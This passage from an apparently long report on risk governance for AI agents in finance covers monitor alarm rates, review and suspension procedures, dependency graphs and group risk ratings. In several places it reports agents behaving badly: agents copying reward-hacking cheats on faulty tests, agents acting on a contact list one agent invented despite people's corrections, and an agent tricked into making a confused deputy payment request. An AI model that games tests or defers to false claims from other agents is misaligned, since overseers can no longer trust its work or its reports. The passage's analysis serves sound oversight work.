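Even a well-calibrated monitor produces false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept a false-alarm rate of 5% for top-tier agents, 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the bottom. The company with 30, 90 and 180 agents in those tiers would expect about 20 false alarms each time it checked them all, 18 of them in the bottom tier. It would make more sense to accept fewer false alarms there and spend the time saved on the top tier.

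Alarms on individual runs are harder to manage. Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's 240 daily runs go wrong and a monitor flags 10% of good runs, the rate Naagarajan and Streif use for their main results. The monitor would raise about 24 false alarms a day, and even if it caught every bad run, only about one alert in eleven would be real. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review. An employee with time for ten cases could read the eight most unusual and two chosen at random, since some failures will look normal.

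Sending more cases to people can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and is likely to approve a harmful action among them. Reviewers also need to know what an action would do, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts often display a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. The clerk should see "pay $9,500 to an account added yesterday" rather than the name of a software function.

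### Staff privacy

Approval times measure the clerk as well as the agent. If only one clerk approves payments, even a team average describes that person's work. The company should tell the clerk what it records and why, limit who can see individual figures, and not use those figures in performance reviews. Otherwise the clerk may leave each invoice open for a minute before approving it.

A four-second median is often a sign that the job is badly designed. The company could give the clerk fewer payments to check or share the work among more people. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, giving long runs of approvals a second check, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside defects found later.

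The logs also contain suppliers' personal data and whatever employees type to the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the full reasoning and tool results kept for as long as other model risk records, typically seven years. The company could keep the record of payments and approvals for that long but delete the free text sooner, unless the law or an open investigation requires keeping it.

### Who may suspend an agent

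It should be easier to stop an agent than to restart it. Software, the clerk and the security staff on duty should all be able to block payments as soon as they detect a serious departure, without waiting for the head of accounts. EU rules on algorithmic trading already require investment firms to have a way to shut down their algorithms, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes.

Restarting the agent after a suspension requires more independent oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output. The head of accounts wants suppliers paid on time and would be under pressure to lift a suspension early. Someone from the risk team should therefore have to agree to the restart, after seeing what caused the alarm and the results of any new tests.

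The bank also has to plan for the invoices that pile up while the agent is suspended, or managers may hesitate to suspend it even with good reason. It could keep enough trained staff to pay urgent invoices, and practise a suspension once a year to check that the payment block works.

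## Agents that depend on other agents

An organization that rates its agents separately can miss risks that arise between them. Suppose a purchasing agent can only write requests, which it sends to the invoice-payment agent. The purchasing agent looks harmless on its own, but a fraudster could trick it into requesting a payment that it has no permission to make. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that language models are especially prone to it because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

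An agent may also accept another agent's mistake as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In 2025 an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

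Agents that share a base model are also likely to make the same mistakes, and even agents built on different models often do. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Few organizations had deliberately connected agents across departments by mid-2026, according to the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. The main exceptions were coding agents that start helper agents, and office agents that affect one another through shared documents and calendars. Most companies can therefore map these connections while there are still few of them.

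### The dependency graph

Narayanan and Nagaraj turn the register into a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every agent that uses its output or calls it as a tool. Software then works through the graph in two passes:

1. It tests every agent and marks the ones that fail.
2. It follows the arrows from each failed agent and blocks every agent it reaches, however many steps away, even if that agent passed its own test.

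A blocked agent keeps its tier, because the block shows only that its inputs are unreliable. The software adds 15 points to an agent's risk score for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. These points help staff see how deeply a failure affects an agent, but they don't affect which agents are blocked.

The simulation had 17 invented agents with 15 dependencies between them. When the trade execution agent failed, the rule blocked six other agents and left ten in service.

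| Blocked agent | Tier | Route from the failed trade agent | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position limit monitor | Middle | Direct | 15 |
| Counterparty exposure calculator | Middle | Direct | 15 |
| Limit-breach alerting agent | Middle | Through the position limit monitor | 20 |
| Internal data retriever | Bottom | Through the position limit monitor | 20 |
| Reference data lookup | Bottom | Through the exposure calculator | 20 |
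| Reporting formatter | Bottom | Through the position limit monitor, then the alerting agent | 25 |

The formatter scores 4.8 out of 38 and passed its own test. But it formats alerts from the alerting agent, which relies on the position limit monitor, which in turn relies on the failed trade agent. The formatter could therefore produce a well-formatted report with wrong positions. Its other source, a document classifier, was still in service, but one unreliable source is enough to block an agent.

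The alerting agent also receives data from a portfolio risk agent that was working normally, so this strict block would also stop warnings based on that data, just when the bank had a fault in its trading systems. It would be safer to let an agent that issues warnings continue with its remaining data, clearly marked as incomplete, or to have staff take over the job.

The simulation also leaves out agents that rely on a lower-tier agent, since all 15 arrows run to an agent in the same tier or a lower one. A real trading agent might well rely on a simple data lookup in the bottom tier. The lookup would get only that tier's 50 test runs, which could easily miss errors that the trading agent would then act on. A company should therefore test each agent at least as thoroughly as the highest-tier agent that relies on it.

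### Loops and missing links

Agents often pass work back and forth. A drafting agent might send a report to a checking agent, revise it and submit it again. Each agent is then downstream of the other, so the arrows in the dependency graph form a loop. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid the loop by making a separate copy of each agent for each round. The first draft leads to the first check, which leads to the second draft, and so on up to a limit that the software enforces. With a limit of five rounds, two agents become ten points in the graph.

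If the checker fails, the rule blocks every draft after the first. The first draft comes before any check, so the rule would still allow it. In practice, the company should stop the whole loop, because the result would go unchecked.

If the purchasing agent calls the invoice agent as a tool, the basic arrow runs from the invoice agent to the purchasing agent. But a confused deputy attack works through the request, which goes the other way. The company should therefore count the request as output too and draw both arrows, which creates another loop.

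Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that their rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, but the proof covers only declared links. If the developers of the position limit monitor forgot to declare that it uses the trade agent's output, the same failure would block two agents instead of six. The other four would keep working with unreliable data, and the register would show them as validated.

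Some links between agents may not appear in any configuration file. In the AI Village, the false contact list spread through a shared folder. A company can find some of these links by searching its logs for files that one agent writes and another reads.

### Rating a group

Suppose a company has one agent that adds new suppliers to its records from emailed forms. A second agent pays invoices of up to $200 without anyone's approval, but only to suppliers already on record. The supplier agent can't pay anyone, and the payment agent can send only small sums to businesses the company knows. Plausible scores in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula put both in the bottom tier:

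| | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 8.6 | Bottom |
| Payment agent | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12.0 | Bottom |
| Both, rated as one system | 8 | 4 | 9.5 | 23.0 | Middle |

Together, the supplier agent and the payment agent can create a supplier and pay it. A fraudster could email a form for an invented business, wait for the supplier agent to add it, and then send 500 invoices for $190 each. The payment agent would pay out $95,000, because its main safeguard is a list that the supplier agent can change.

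Liu and colleagues give a group the highest tier among its members, because a high-risk agent's effects can easily spread to the others. This rule is quick to apply and usually cautious, but here every member is in the bottom tier, so the group is too, despite the fraud risk. ARC itself would put the payment agent in the top tier because its payments are irreversible, so the mistake depends on how the company scores the members. The rule can also rate a group too highly. If the invoice agent sends a nightly summary to 20 harmless reporting agents, all 21 end up in the top tier, even if none of the 20 can send anything back.

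Rating the whole workflow as one system does catch the fraud. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supports this approach by proving that two agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe on every input when alone.

But a single rating for the workflow ignores any barriers between its agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which one agent can only approve payments and another can only make them. The core of the operating system enforces this split, so an attacker who takes over one agent still can't pay anyone. This team looks the same as a single agent with both permissions if it is rated as one system.

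The barrier should count for less if the two agents don't really check each other. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents may in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Shared blind spots also weaken the barrier. If two agents each miss 10% of forged invoices, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when the agents run on the same base model and miss the same forgeries.

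Nagaraj and Lee propose a charge for shared dependencies. The company adds up the harm that all the agents on one base model could do if the model failed, with no discount for having many agents. This covers agents in different departments that never exchange work, which a workflow rating would miss. But the fraud works equally well if the supplier agent and the payment agent run on different base models, and the charge does not reflect the risk they pose together in that case.

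A company could rate a group of connected agents at least as high as its highest-tier member, and assess the group as one system whenever its members can do something together that none can do alone. Accountants already know many of the dangerous combinations of duties, because they avoid giving them to one employee. The company can check whether any connected agents hold such a combination between them. It should separately track its total exposure to each base model.

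### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with six commercial models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and about 80% of these ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

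Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected. In most team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. Software usually labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

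| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team that knew how acceptance worked, before any work was visible | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
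| On a new problem, after seeing an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |
| In networks of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, without a cheating neighbour | 2% |

The "accepted" label seems to work partly as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The rate probably stayed high because agents could still learn from the cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled as accepted.

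Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company shouldn't assume that a particular maker's models never copy cheats.

These rates don't predict how often agents would cheat in an accounts department. Every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also faded in some conditions. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated on the new problem, close to the 32% that cheated without exposure. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

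The experiments are still strong evidence against approving an agent for teamwork after testing it alone. Five hundred solo runs could measure the 7% rate quite precisely without revealing the 94%. Validators should also test the agent with examples of other agents' bad work. For example, they could compare how the invoice agent handles the same invoices with and without a shared log in which another agent skipped the delivery notes and the system accepted the result. Connecting an approved agent to a shared record should trigger a review.

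Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the agents as they will run in practice and introducing faults, such as corrupted messages or a missing agent. Vaid suggests keeping bad examples from spreading by labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheating attempts from the record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

### Dependence on a few base models

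Agents that never exchange anything can still fail together if they run on the same base model. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically why adding more agents does not reduce this risk. The following example converts their illustration to dollars for a company with 300 agents on one model.

Ordinary mistakes cost an average of $150 per agent each month. In 3% of months, a fault in the shared model costs another $1,000 per agent. The expected cost is 150 + 0.03 × 1,000 = $180 per agent. To see how bad things can get, take the average over the worst 5% of months. These include all the months with a shared fault, which make up three fifths of them, so the average is

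150 + (0.03 / 0.05) × 1,000 = $750 per agent

or $225,000 in total. With 3,000 agents, the average would still be about $750 each. Without the shared fault, the independent mistakes would largely even out, and the average would stay close to $150 even in the worst months.

Faults can also pass from agent to agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the size of an outbreak depends on the average number of other agents that each compromised agent infects. If that number is below one, the outbreak stays small. If it is two, the outbreak can reach about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 20%. Technical barriers may not be enough if agents can also persuade one another. If each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can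 reach 31% of the agents.

All these results are theoretical and follow from simplified assumptions, such as random connections between agents. The simulations that check them use invented numbers. Nagaraj and Lee did not measure how often a shared model fails, how easily faults spread between real agents, or how many financial firms depend on the same provider. They also argue that agents on different models could fail together if they defer to one another more under stress, but they call this increased deference a conjecture. In an experiment they cite, AI agents without special instructions followed the crowd less than financial professionals did.

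The central point about shared faults is convincing even without such data, because it requires only that one fault can affect many agents at once. The recommendation to limit dependence on any single model is less certain, because it works only if the alternatives fail at different times and perform about as well. Gray Swan's tests showed that some models cheat far more often than others, so a company that moved a third of its agents to a much worse model could do more harm than it prevented.

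A company with one provider can reduce some of the risk by moving a tenth of its agents to each new model version before the rest. In the example, a fault that staff caught at that stage would cost $30,000 instead of $300,000. Moving agents in stages would not help if the provider's whole service went down, so for agents it can't do without, the company could test another provider's model in advance and keep it ready.
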